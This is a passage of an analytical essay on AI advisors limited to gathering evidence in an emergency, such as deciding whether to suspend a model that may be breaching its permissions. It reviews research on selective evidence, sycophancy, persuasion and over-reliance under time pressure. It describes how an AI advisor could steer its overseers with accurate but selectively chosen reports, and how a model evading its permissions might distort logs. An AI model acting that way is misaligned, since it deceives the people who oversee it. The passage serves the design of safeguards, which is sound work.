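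Probabilities are even harder to test. Suppose the advisor rates the risk of serious harm at 2 percent in many emergencies, and the staff want to rule out a true risk of 6.75 percent. They would need about 43 such cases with no serious harm. But even if 2 percent is right, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of the 43 will end in serious harm, and the company would then have waited four years without getting its answer.

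Companies could build a record much faster by sharing their cases. Thirty companies with ten emergencies a year each could pool 300 cases in one year, as long as the emergencies were similar and every company used the same advisor. They would also have to tell one another about incidents they might prefer to keep private.

Testing the advisor on old emergencies would be quicker still, but its training data may include how they ended. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites research in which telling a model to disregard everything after a certain date did not make it respond like a model that had never been trained on that information. Old, unpublished incidents would make a better test, if the company has enough of them.

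### Does an ordinary record carry over to emergencies?

Because emergencies are rare, people may want to judge an advisor by its record on everyday questions. Skill at reading logs and estimating how often things go wrong should also be useful in an emergency, and a poor everyday record is a good reason not to trust the advisor.

A good everyday record is much weaker evidence, because failures in unusual cases may not show up in it. Suppose an advisor is wrong in 1 percent of ordinary cases and 30 percent of emergencies, and one case in 100 is an emergency. Its overall error rate is only about 1.3 percent. A record of 300 cases would include about three emergencies, and the advisor would have a 34 percent chance of getting all three right.

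Emergencies probably differ from forecasting tests, which use questions with clear answers, and enough of them to compare scores. The staff's question is about a particular model, and the evidence is in private logs that may be incomplete. If the model is deliberately evading its permissions, it may also have made the evidence misleading, which rarely happens with a question about an election. The company should therefore keep a separate record for emergencies, even if it is short.

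The staff's judgment hasn't passed the 3/*q* test either. The five of them may have handled only two or three such incidents in their careers, and nobody requires them to make 300 correct decisions before trusting them with another. It would be unfair to reject the AI's judgment for lacking a record that the staff also lack.

Finding out whether the staff or the AI has better judgment can take far fewer cases than proving that either is nearly always right. Suppose they disagree about five emergencies, and the AI is right in all five. If they were equally good, this would happen only about 3 percent of the time. The company could start collecting such cases now by having the AI record a judgment in every emergency and keeping it hidden from the staff until they have made their choice. This wouldn't save any time on those decisions, and the company might never learn who was right about some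 of them, but within a few years it might have useful evidence about whose judgment to prefer.

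## Can accurate evidence still push a decision the wrong way?

An AI advisor that never recommends anything can still steer people with selective evidence, which is a set of accurate items chosen so that together they mislead. This is the strongest objection to limiting advisors to checkable tasks, because the limit relies on people checking what the AI gives them, and they can check every item without finding anything wrong.

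### Eight reports out of 20

Suppose 20 incident reports bear on whether the breach in the running example is real. Ten support a real breach and ten support a mislabelled permission. The staff start out thinking the two explanations are equally likely, and each report doubles the odds of the explanation it supports. If they read all 20, the doublings cancel out and the chance of a real breach stays at 50 percent.

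But the AI advisor returns only eight reports, seven that point to a wrong label and one that points to a real breach. That leaves six doublings in favor of a wrong label, so the odds are 64 to 1 and the chance of a real breach falls to about 1.5 percent. The staff open all eight reports and confirm that each one exists, supports the claim and means what the AI said it means.

The company's threshold for suspending the model was a 17 or 33 percent chance of a real breach, depending on how much harm a needless suspension does. The company should suspend the model under either threshold if it has all 20 reports, but would leave it running if it had only these eight.

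Leaving out just three reports is enough to change the decision under the lower threshold. If the AI returns all ten reports that point to a wrong label but only seven of the ten that point to a breach, the odds are 8 to 1 against a breach, so the chance of a real breach is 11 percent.

Staff could check whether the AI found the reports they already know about, but that wouldn't reliably reveal omissions. If they know a random three of the 20 reports, an AI that returned only eight would include all three about 5 percent of the time, but one that returned 17 would do so about 60 percent of the time.

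Real reports don't all carry equal weight, and several may describe the same incident. Staff who noticed this would less than double the odds for each report, so they would end up less confident than 64 to 1 but still lean the wrong way.

### Assuming the worst about what is missing

Economic theory offers some hope when a sender can withhold information but can't lie. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a seller who may keep quiet about his product. In equilibrium, buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavorable. A seller with a fairly good product therefore has to disclose what he knows, or buyers will assume the product is bad. Once he does, the sellers who stay silent look even worse, so the next best also has to disclose. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the sellers with the worst products have nothing to gain by disclosing.

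If the staff knew that exactly 20 reports existed and that the AI leaned toward a wrong label, they could use the same reasoning and count every missing report as evidence of a real breach. Suppose the AI showed them seven reports against a breach and one for it. They would assume that the other 12 pointed to a breach, which makes 13 against seven and odds of 64 to 1 for a breach. The AI would do better to show all ten reports against a breach. The staff would then assume that the other ten pointed to a breach and arrive at even odds, which is the right answer.

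In an emergency, the staff usually don't know how many reports exist. If there are only eight, which is possible, the odds of 64 to 1 in favor of a wrong label are correct. The staff can't distinguish an AI that is hiding a report from one that has nothing to hide, so they can't safely treat its silence as a sign of hiding. In models with this kind of uncertainty, senders always withhold something.

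The staff may not know which way the AI leans. A salesman wants to sell, but an AI advisor might favor suspending the model, favor leaving it running or have no preference. If the staff correct for a bias that isn't there, they'll misread good evidence. This is a real drawback of barring recommendations, because when an AI openly argues for leaving the model running, people at least know which missing evidence to worry about.

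### When people can check only part of a case

Even if the staff had all 20 reports, they might not have time to read them. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies what rule a listener should follow when the speaker knows both facts on which a request depends but the listener can check only one.

Suppose a request depends on two facts, each with a score equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the request is justified if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who always checks the first score, and accepts if it is at least a half, will be wrong 25 percent of the time. Letting the speaker choose which score to reveal doesn't help if the listener keeps the same standard, because too many unjustified requests have one score of at least a half. But if the listener raises the standard to two-thirds, with the speaker still choosing, the error rate falls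 to about 17 percent.

Letting the speaker choose the evidence is therefore useful as long as the listener demands stronger evidence when the speaker picked it. If the staff have time to read only two reports closely, they can let the AI choose them, but two reports that the AI picked as its strongest should persuade them less than two they picked at random. In *Selected Facts*, a later model, a sender won't always reveal the strongest fact in her favor, so her case may be stronger than it looks.

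Someone who supplies evidence can also steer a decision by choosing how to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. In the example, 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

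The judge would acquit all 100 defendants without an investigation, and would convict only the 30 guilty ones after a perfect investigation. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts them all. Half of the people convicted are innocent, even though nobody lied or hid a result and the judge reasoned correctly.

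This is a good argument for specified analyses, which don't let the AI pick an investigation that favors one side. But when the staff ask the AI to suggest the analysis, it can still pick one that favors a side, even if they approve the suggestion.

### Selection without a motive

An AI advisor can also select evidence just by being agreeable. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to go along with what its user already believes. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied it in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a game in which 557 people tried to guess a rule about three numbers. They all saw 2-4-6 first, and the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another example.

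Of the people who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule. Only 8.4 percent found it when the examples fit both the rule and their own guess, as 8-10-12 would for someone who guessed "increases by 2." When the chatbot had no special instructions about which examples to give, 5.9 percent found the rule, and people's confidence rose about as much as when the researchers told the chatbot to be sycophantic.

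Batista and Griffiths show that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. To update a belief in a hypothesis *h*, you multiply its prior probability by *p*(*d* | *h*), the chance of seeing example *d* if *h* were true. This works if the example comes from the world. But if the AI drew it from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), where *h*\* is your current guess, the example depends on your guess and not on the truth. Averaged over many people, beliefs get no closer to the truth, while each person becomes surer of their first guess.

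The staff can easily cause this themselves. If they ask the AI advisor to find earlier cases of mislabelled permissions, they'll get accurate reports, but only about mislabelled permissions. They should instead ask for every report of unauthorized access, whatever the cause.

### Who decides what counts as enough evidence?

Even an AI with no bias toward the user or an outcome has to decide what to include, and philosophers have long argued that such decisions involve values. Richard Rudner made the classic case in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt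 buckles isn't defective.

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that it also arises before anyone draws a conclusion. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Counting borderline slides as tumors risks a false alarm, while leaving them out risks missing a danger.

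An AI advisor makes similar choices when it gathers reports. Suppose it leaves out any report that is less than 90 percent likely to be relevant. If labelling mistakes are common and well documented, while real breaches are rare and leave confusing records, the AI would leave out more evidence of breaches than of labelling mistakes, without anyone in the company having decided to take that risk.

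Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the probability is correct, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), suggested that scientists can hedge until their claims are beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a wide range.

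Hedging works well when only a few reports are doubtful. The AI can put them on a separate list instead of quietly keeping or dropping them. But if it passes on every doubt, the staff will have to do much of the reading they wanted to avoid. Rudner is right that somebody has to set a threshold, but the staff can do that instead of the AI. If they think missing a relevant report is nine times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, they can tell the AI to include any report with at least a 10 percent chance of being relevant. The AI still estimates that chance, so it still makes part of the judgment.

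### Institutions that separate evidence from advice

Governments have spent decades trying to get evidence from experts without letting the experts make policy. In its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, urged regulators to distinguish risk assessment, such as estimating how dangerous a chemical is, from risk management, which is deciding what to do about it.

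The Council didn't want separate organizations for the two jobs, because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other. It also recognized that science leaves gaps in an assessment, such as how to estimate the effects of low doses in people from the effects of high doses in animals. It recommended that agencies write guidelines in advance for filling these gaps, so that assessors wouldn't make up a new answer in each case.

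*Science and Decisions* (2009), the Council's review of the results, kept the distinction but found that major assessments had become very slow, with some taking more than ten years, and often didn't fit the decisions regulators faced. It recommended discussing the options before the assessment begins. Confinement could fail in the same way if staff have the AI advisor collect evidence before considering how they might use it.

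The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes its reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and judged its process successful overall, but criticized some authors for expressing high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them. A rule against recommendations doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

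Agreeing not to recommend a policy doesn't prevent disputes over which accurate numbers policymakers see first. In 2014, government delegates approving an IPCC summary removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report.

US intelligence agencies let their analysts make judgments but not advocate policies. After the failures over September 11 and Iraqi weapons, the agencies adopted standards that call for separating evidence from assumptions, explaining uncertainty and considering alternative explanations. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people grade 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems against these standards. The graders agreed poorly, and they recommended using at least three per report. The study did not test whether following the standards leads to better intelligence.

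These institutions also have review panels and, in the IPCC's case, years to work. A company with ten hours to decide can copy only their preparation, for instance by writing guidelines in advance on which reports count as relevant and how to treat doubtful ones.

### How far do accurate facts move people?

One-sided facts change people's minds a lot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who received no warning. An automatic fact-checker rated 95.7 percent of the chatbot's 12,681 claims accurate. In about three-quarters of the conversations that contained checkable claims, every claim passed.

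The researchers chose policies on which people had been fairly easy to persuade. Policy questions also lack agreed correct answers, so some participants may have moved toward better-informed views. But the result makes it unlikely that checking individual facts would protect people from a one-sided case.

AI advisors can also produce more facts than people can weigh. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including elite debaters who had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

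The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and held it to human-length replies, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners could barely tell true claims from false ones, since a persuader's share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much people felt their partner had made things up.

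Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people they contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring for an election next year, but an urgent decision may be made before the effect fades.

Misleading statements seem to be harder to recognize than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong? (2026)* reports that AI persuaders made false statements in 51 percent of conversations and true but misleading ones in 37 percent. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other label. If people looking for misleading statements can't agree on them, a hurried reader will probably miss many.

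### Does it help to stop the AI from arguing?

Confinement would rule out the conversations in these experiments, because an advisor that only finds and summarizes evidence shouldn't argue for anything. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much this matters. In the study, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. People also named the books they thought were promoted. The last column gives the average share of those books that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

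| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and concealed its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

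The neutral chatbot did not influence people significantly more than the search engine did, but the chatbot that argued influenced them at more than twice the neutral chatbot's rate. This is the best evidence here for confinement, because it suggests most of the influence comes from argument. However, the study tested where the system placed a book, and hiding the competing books could have a larger effect.

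Summaries can still influence people without addressing them directly. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health topics. An AI summary that stressed benefits or harms shifted attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with a page without one. The effect on attitudes was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

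Reading order also matters. In *First Impressions*, by Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), 278 people judged products from AI summaries and customer reviews. Whichever they saw first anchored their opinion, and only the reviews could displace an existing anchor. People also underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The researchers made some summaries negative by rewriting positive ones, so the study is about tone and order rather than selective accuracy.

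An AI may change the tone of a source when summarizing it, even if no one asks it to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content (2025)* found that most of the models tested changed the source's framing, for example from neutral to negative, in about 15 percent of summaries. One small model did so in 34.5 percent. These models are far behind current ones, which may preserve tone better. Staff can reduce the risk by reading a few raw records before any summary and by strictly limiting the summary's length.

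### Setting the search rules

The most useful protection is to keep the AI from selecting the evidence wherever possible. The staff can have an ordinary program list every file in the folders they chose, and require the AI advisor to mark each one as included or excluded, with a reason. A skeptical reader needs to know how many reports exist to force disclosure, and the list gives the staff that number for those folders, so the AI can't leave out a file without them being able to notice.

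The AI could still give a bad reason for excluding a file. Suppose the folders contain 200 files, 20 of them relevant, and the AI includes 17 of the relevant ones and excludes everything else. If a staff member opens 30 of the 183 excluded files at random, which takes half an hour at a minute each, there's a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of the three relevant files it missed. Starting with excluded files that mention unauthorized access would be better, since there will be fewer of them and a larger share will be relevant. Neither check would find files in a folder that nobody listed.

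### A second search

A second AI system can search the same folders without seeing the first one's results. *(Fact) Check Your Bias (2025)* reports that an automatic fact-checking system retrieved substantially different evidence when researchers slanted its prompts toward or against a claim, although its final verdicts hardly changed. To make the two searches differ, the staff could tell one system to look for signs of a real breach and the other for signs of a wrong label, then read what both found.

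Two independent searches also give a rough estimate of how many reports are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking and releasing the animals from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. If the first AI finds eight reports, the second finds ten, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 10 / 4, or 20. The staff have 14 different reports, so about six are probably missing.

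This estimate is too low if both systems tend to miss the same obscure reports. If the second system's ten reports included all eight of the first system's, the estimate would be only ten, however many reports both had missed. A small overlap is therefore a clear sign that a lot of evidence is missing, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that the systems found most of it.

### Asking for the best contrary evidence

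The staff can also require the AI to include the strongest evidence against the conclusion its summary seems to support. In the example, the AI would have to add a good report pointing to a real breach. This is quick and might reveal an explanation that nobody had considered.

But the AI still decides which contrary evidence is strongest, and experiments give little reason to think that seeing both sides improves people's judgment. *Confirmation bias (2025)* found no evidence that people were more accurate when they saw AI arguments for each of two answers. In the number game, people who got examples chosen to contradict their guess found the rule 14.1 percent of the time, about half as often as people who got random examples.

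Giving each side equal space can also mislead. Suppose 18 of the 20 reports pointed to a real breach and two to a wrong label. The true odds of a breach would be 65,536 to 1, but if the AI supplied only the best two reports on each side, the staff would see even odds. They should ask for all the relevant reports or, if there are too many to read, a random sample that a program draws from the full list.

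### Warnings and missing reports

Warnings seem to help somewhat when they explain what the AI is trying to do. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a label saying the chatbot was an AI made no meaningful difference, but telling people it had instructions to change their minds, and showing them those instructions, cut the chatbot's effect from 12.6 points to 6.3. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion (2026)* also reports a benefit from general warnings. In the e-book experiment, however, the warning and labels didn't significantly reduce the share of people who chose sponsored books.

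The staff wrote their AI advisor's instructions, so they won't learn much from rereading them. They should worry about any aims the system picked up in training, which nobody can specify in a warning.

The staff can protect themselves better by calculating how much missing evidence would change their decision. After seeing the eight reports, they put the odds at 64 to 1 that the label was wrong. Each unseen report of equal strength that points to a breach would halve those odds. Four would reduce them to 4 to 1, which means a 20 percent chance of a real breach, above the lower threshold for suspending the model. The staff can use this number without knowing how many reports exist. If the AI could plausibly have missed or withheld four such reports, they should spend their next hour searching for them before relying on the eight they have.

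## How do people under time pressure use AI help, with and without recommendations?

Safeguards against selective evidence work only if the five staff members still use them when the deadline is close. People short of time may check less, or rely on the AI advisor's opinion if it offers one. One argument for confinement is that people decide better when they don't see that opinion. Experiments support this in some situations, but in others people do clearly worse without a recommendation.

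### Curing aliens against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people play doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, players saw a list of symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines, and had to choose one medicine. The best choice scored 1 point, a medicine that worked but covered fewer symptoms scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing.

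An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a half-point medicine 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time, so a player who always followed it would average 0.7 points. It also gave a short reason that players could easily check. Some players saw this advice before answering. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A smaller group got no advice. The researchers created time pressure with on-screen timers, including one that counted down 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero.

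In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute rounds with and without timers. Those who saw the advice first accepted 51 percent of the AI's bad recommendations (for a wrong or half-point medicine) without timers and 56 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had hurried in a timed round kept hurrying in later rounds without timers, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The researchers therefore gave each of 316 new people a single 20-minute round, either with timers or without.

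| AI advice | Timers | Average score | Seconds per alien | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Before the player answered | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Before the player answered | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Time pressure made people who saw the advice first accept much more of the bad advice. They were also about a quarter faster than people who had to answer first and scored about the same, so they earned about 1.08 points a minute, compared with 0.83. A doctor with a long queue might therefore reasonably prefer to see the advice first. The staff in the running example have only one decision to make, so they gain much less from speed. If they use a recommendation at all, they should write down their own choice before they read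 it.

The experiment also supports using recommendations. Time pressure cut the average score of people without advice from 0.66 to 0.51, but barely affected people who had it. Seeing the AI's advice first raised scores by 0.11 points per alien without timers and by 0.23 with them. However, every kind of AI help in the experiment included a recommendation. An AI that only pointed out which rules applied to the alien's symptoms might have helped just as much.

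Some people accepted bad advice much more readily than others, and those who accepted it early in the round tended to keep doing so. Swaroop and colleagues split the players in half by how much bad advice they accepted. The half that accepted less scored higher than both the AI alone and people working without it. The other half did not reliably beat the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, players in this second half were right about 55 percent of the time when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they had to answer before seeing it. A company could plant errors in a practice exercise to find out who catches them, and have those people do the checking in an emergency.

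The players were laypeople solving puzzles that contained all the information they needed, and nobody suffered if they were wrong. Experts with a real patient may behave differently. Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider a first answer. Staff who read a recommendation five minutes before the deadline may reject good advice because they have too little time to think about it.

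### Evidence or an answer?

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared evidence with advice more directly. Eighty online workers judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, such as the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons and only one spacecraft has visited it. Some workers saw ten passages that a search program had found on Wikipedia, while others saw ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation based on the same passages.

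People were right 59 percent of the time when they saw only the claim, 73 percent with the passages, and 74 percent with the explanations. They took about 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and only one minute with the explanations. The averages therefore favor explanations for anyone in a hurry, but the results were very different depending on whether ChatGPT's verdict was correct.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
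|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who were given a wrong explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably didn't notice the errors. Those who did reject a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. That clue may be rarer in explanations from newer models.

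Whether people should get the passages or the explanation depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right a share *a* of the time, people with explanations are right 0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) of the time, and people with passages 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*). People do better with explanations when *a* is above about 70 percent. ChatGPT was right 78 percent of the time, so people did slightly better with its explanations. If an AI were right 95 percent of the time and people responded in the same way, they would be right 84 percent of the time with explanations and 78 percent with passages.

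This experiment used GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably be right more often on such claims. That supports having the AI give advice on questions where people know it does well. But an AI advisor with an excellent everyday record may still be wrong in 30 percent of emergencies, and at that rate its advice would be no better than evidence alone.

The workers had no time limit. Someone with a deadline might read only the first two of the ten passages, which total nearly 1,900 words, and miss the sentence that settles the question. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5 percent of the claims, and people did worse when some of it was missing. The experiment had only 16 people per group. Every claim also had a definite answer, whereas an overall risk assessment is harder to judge from a few passages.

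### Pilots who need another airport

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested AI help that starts before the emergency. They put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator and gave each of them one of four versions of a tablet tool. All four versions listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distances, and the basic version did only that.

In an emergency, the second version recommended up to three airports. The third version never recommended an airport, but highlighted possible problems, such as a strong crosswind, throughout the flight. The last version combined the highlights with recommendations. (A hand-tuned formula produced the recommendations, but the pilots could not easily work out why it favored an airport.)

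In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the tool recommended nearby Hanover. It did not account for the other Hamburg-bound planes that would go there too. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about the extra traffic.

| Version of the tool | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| Basic list | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 |
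| Highlights and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the pilots who saw recommendations alone did significantly worse than those who saw the basic list. This supports withholding recommendations from experts, but it is weak evidence that highlights are safer, because the results for the two versions differed by only two pilots. If the true rates were 75 and 50 percent, the researchers would have needed about 58 pilots per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

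The highlights also caused problems. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red, including those in Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Many pilots considered the wet runways harmless but still found the red hard to ignore. Staff may similarly give too much weight to log entries that an AI advisor marks in red, even if every entry is accurate.

The Hamburg scenario gave pilots plenty of time, so it doesn't show whether a deadline makes them overlook more. The other two scenarios were more urgent. After an engine failure, pilots with highlights chose an airport 99 seconds faster on average than pilots with the basic list. Pilots with recommendations were 85 seconds faster than those with the basic list, so the recommendations saved no more time than the highlights.

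When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, most pilots checked little beyond the first airport in the table. Pilots who had both highlights and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those who had only recommendations, though the difference could be due to chance. Many of them had used the highlights to plan earlier in the flight, and the recommendation then confirmed their plan. Pilots without a plan had to check the recommendation from scratch.

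The staff can copy this by having the AI advisor keep a current list of permission changes and past incidents, and by reading that list before anything goes wrong. They should also decide how the AI sorts its lists, for example by date. If rushed people look only at the first item, an AI that chooses the order can influence them almost as much as one that makes recommendations.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest benefit was putting a lot of information in one place. Seventeen found recommendations useful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

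### Nurses and misleading predictions

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* by Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), about 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient from 1 to 10. Depending on the case, they saw an AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI highlights on the patient's vital signs, both or neither.

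*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how AI predictions affected nurses' ability to tell emergencies from other cases. Nurses did 53 to 67 percent better than they did without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

A drop of more than 100 percent means that nurses were more worried about non-emergency patients than about emergency patients. Suppose they would normally rate emergency patients 4 points higher than the others. A 100 percent drop would make the ratings equal, and a 120 percent drop would put emergency patients 0.8 points lower. Some drops of more than 100 percent occurred in cases that nurses handled easily without AI.

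Highlights alone had a similar but weaker effect. Removing the prediction therefore reduced both the harm from a bad AI and the benefit from a good one, though some harm remained. A hospital can estimate how often its tool misleads nurses and decide whether the reduction in harm justifies losing some of the benefit. The staff in the running example can't estimate this for their AI advisor, which is a reason to prefer help that does less damage when it is wrong.

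### When is a check worth the time?

People may over-rely on AI because they skip checks that seem to take more time or effort than they are worth. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, cites a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made a recommendation easier to verify. If so, people who accept bad advice may be managing their time sensibly, and the best remedy would be to make checking easier.

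Suppose the staff think there is a 5 percent chance that the AI's session count is wrong, and a half-hour check would catch the error 80 percent of the time. If acting on a wrong count would do 5 units of harm, the check prevents an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 5, or 0.2 units. The check is worth doing if they have half an hour to spare. But if they could prevent 0.3 units of harm by spending the same half hour comparing their options, they should skip the check.

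A deadline changes this calculation. Each minute becomes more valuable because the staff have to take it from other work, and a hurried check catches fewer errors. If it finds the error only half the time, it prevents 0.125 units of harm rather than 0.2. So a deadline can make it reasonable to skip a check that would be worth doing on a quiet day, even though the AI is no more reliable and a mistake is just as harmful.

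Fok and Weld would call it appropriate to rely on an AI that could be expected to outperform the person, even if its advice turned out to be wrong. This is a fair way to judge the staff afterward. Most experiments, including those with aliens and pilots, count any acceptance of bad advice as overreliance, so some of what they count as overreliance may have been reasonable.

Checks that take little effort are still not enough for hard questions. In one of Zhang's experiments, 200 people guessed someone's profession from a short biography with AI help. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for easy biographies, but they helped less as the biographies got harder and tended to increase overreliance for the hardest ones. The explanations showed which parts of a biography had influenced the AI, which helps only people who already have some idea of the answer. For the same reason, an AI advisor's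 explanation of its overall judgment may not help staff much if they have no firm view of the risk.

Experience with an AI may not help much either. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 people did 50 tasks, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions with breaks. Both groups became faster and accepted more bad advice as they went on, so spreading the work out doesn't seem to prevent the problem. A company that uses its AI advisor every day could enter an emergency with staff who habitually accept its advice.

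The effort of checking also can't explain everything that went wrong in these experiments. In Si and colleagues' study, people who saw both passages and an explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than those who saw only the passages, so they had apparently done the reading. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right 43 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people who had only the passages. With groups this small, the difference could be chance. In the experiment with nurses, the AI's predictions seemed to change how the nurses thought about the patients. AI Frontiers reports that the nurses didn't do worse because they were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

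If an opinion can influence people even while they are reading the evidence, making the evidence easier to read won't fully protect them. The staff should therefore finish checking before they open any recommendation. This adds no work if they have to do the checks anyway.

### What does it cost to withhold a recommendation?

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured what people lose when they can't see an AI's opinion. In the first experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up online, earned more for accurate answers, and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

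People who saw the AI's estimate were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3 percent). Agarwal and colleagues predicted from these results that people without the estimate would be right only 67.3 percent of the time. In a second experiment, accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of their predictions, and people did significantly worse without the estimate. Withholding it therefore leads to about six fewer correct answers in every 100.

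People would have done even better if they had followed the AI whenever it was confident. They trusted their own information too much, and 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false were true. But their judgment did help when the AI was unsure. When it gave a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, they were right 62 percent of the time.

The best arrangement let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and left the other statements to people. The predicted accuracy was 75.1 percent if people saw the AI's estimates for their statements. If they didn't, it was 74.8 percent, with a slightly different set of statements left to people. So nearly all the benefit of the AI came from the statements it decided alone.

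This is good evidence for partial deference. It also shows that withholding the AI's opinion can lose almost nothing if people decide only the cases where the AI is unsure. The loss comes from making people decide the cases on which a confident AI would usually be right, and confinement does this whenever staff ignore a good risk assessment that they couldn't check.

### Can people trust an AI both too much and too little?

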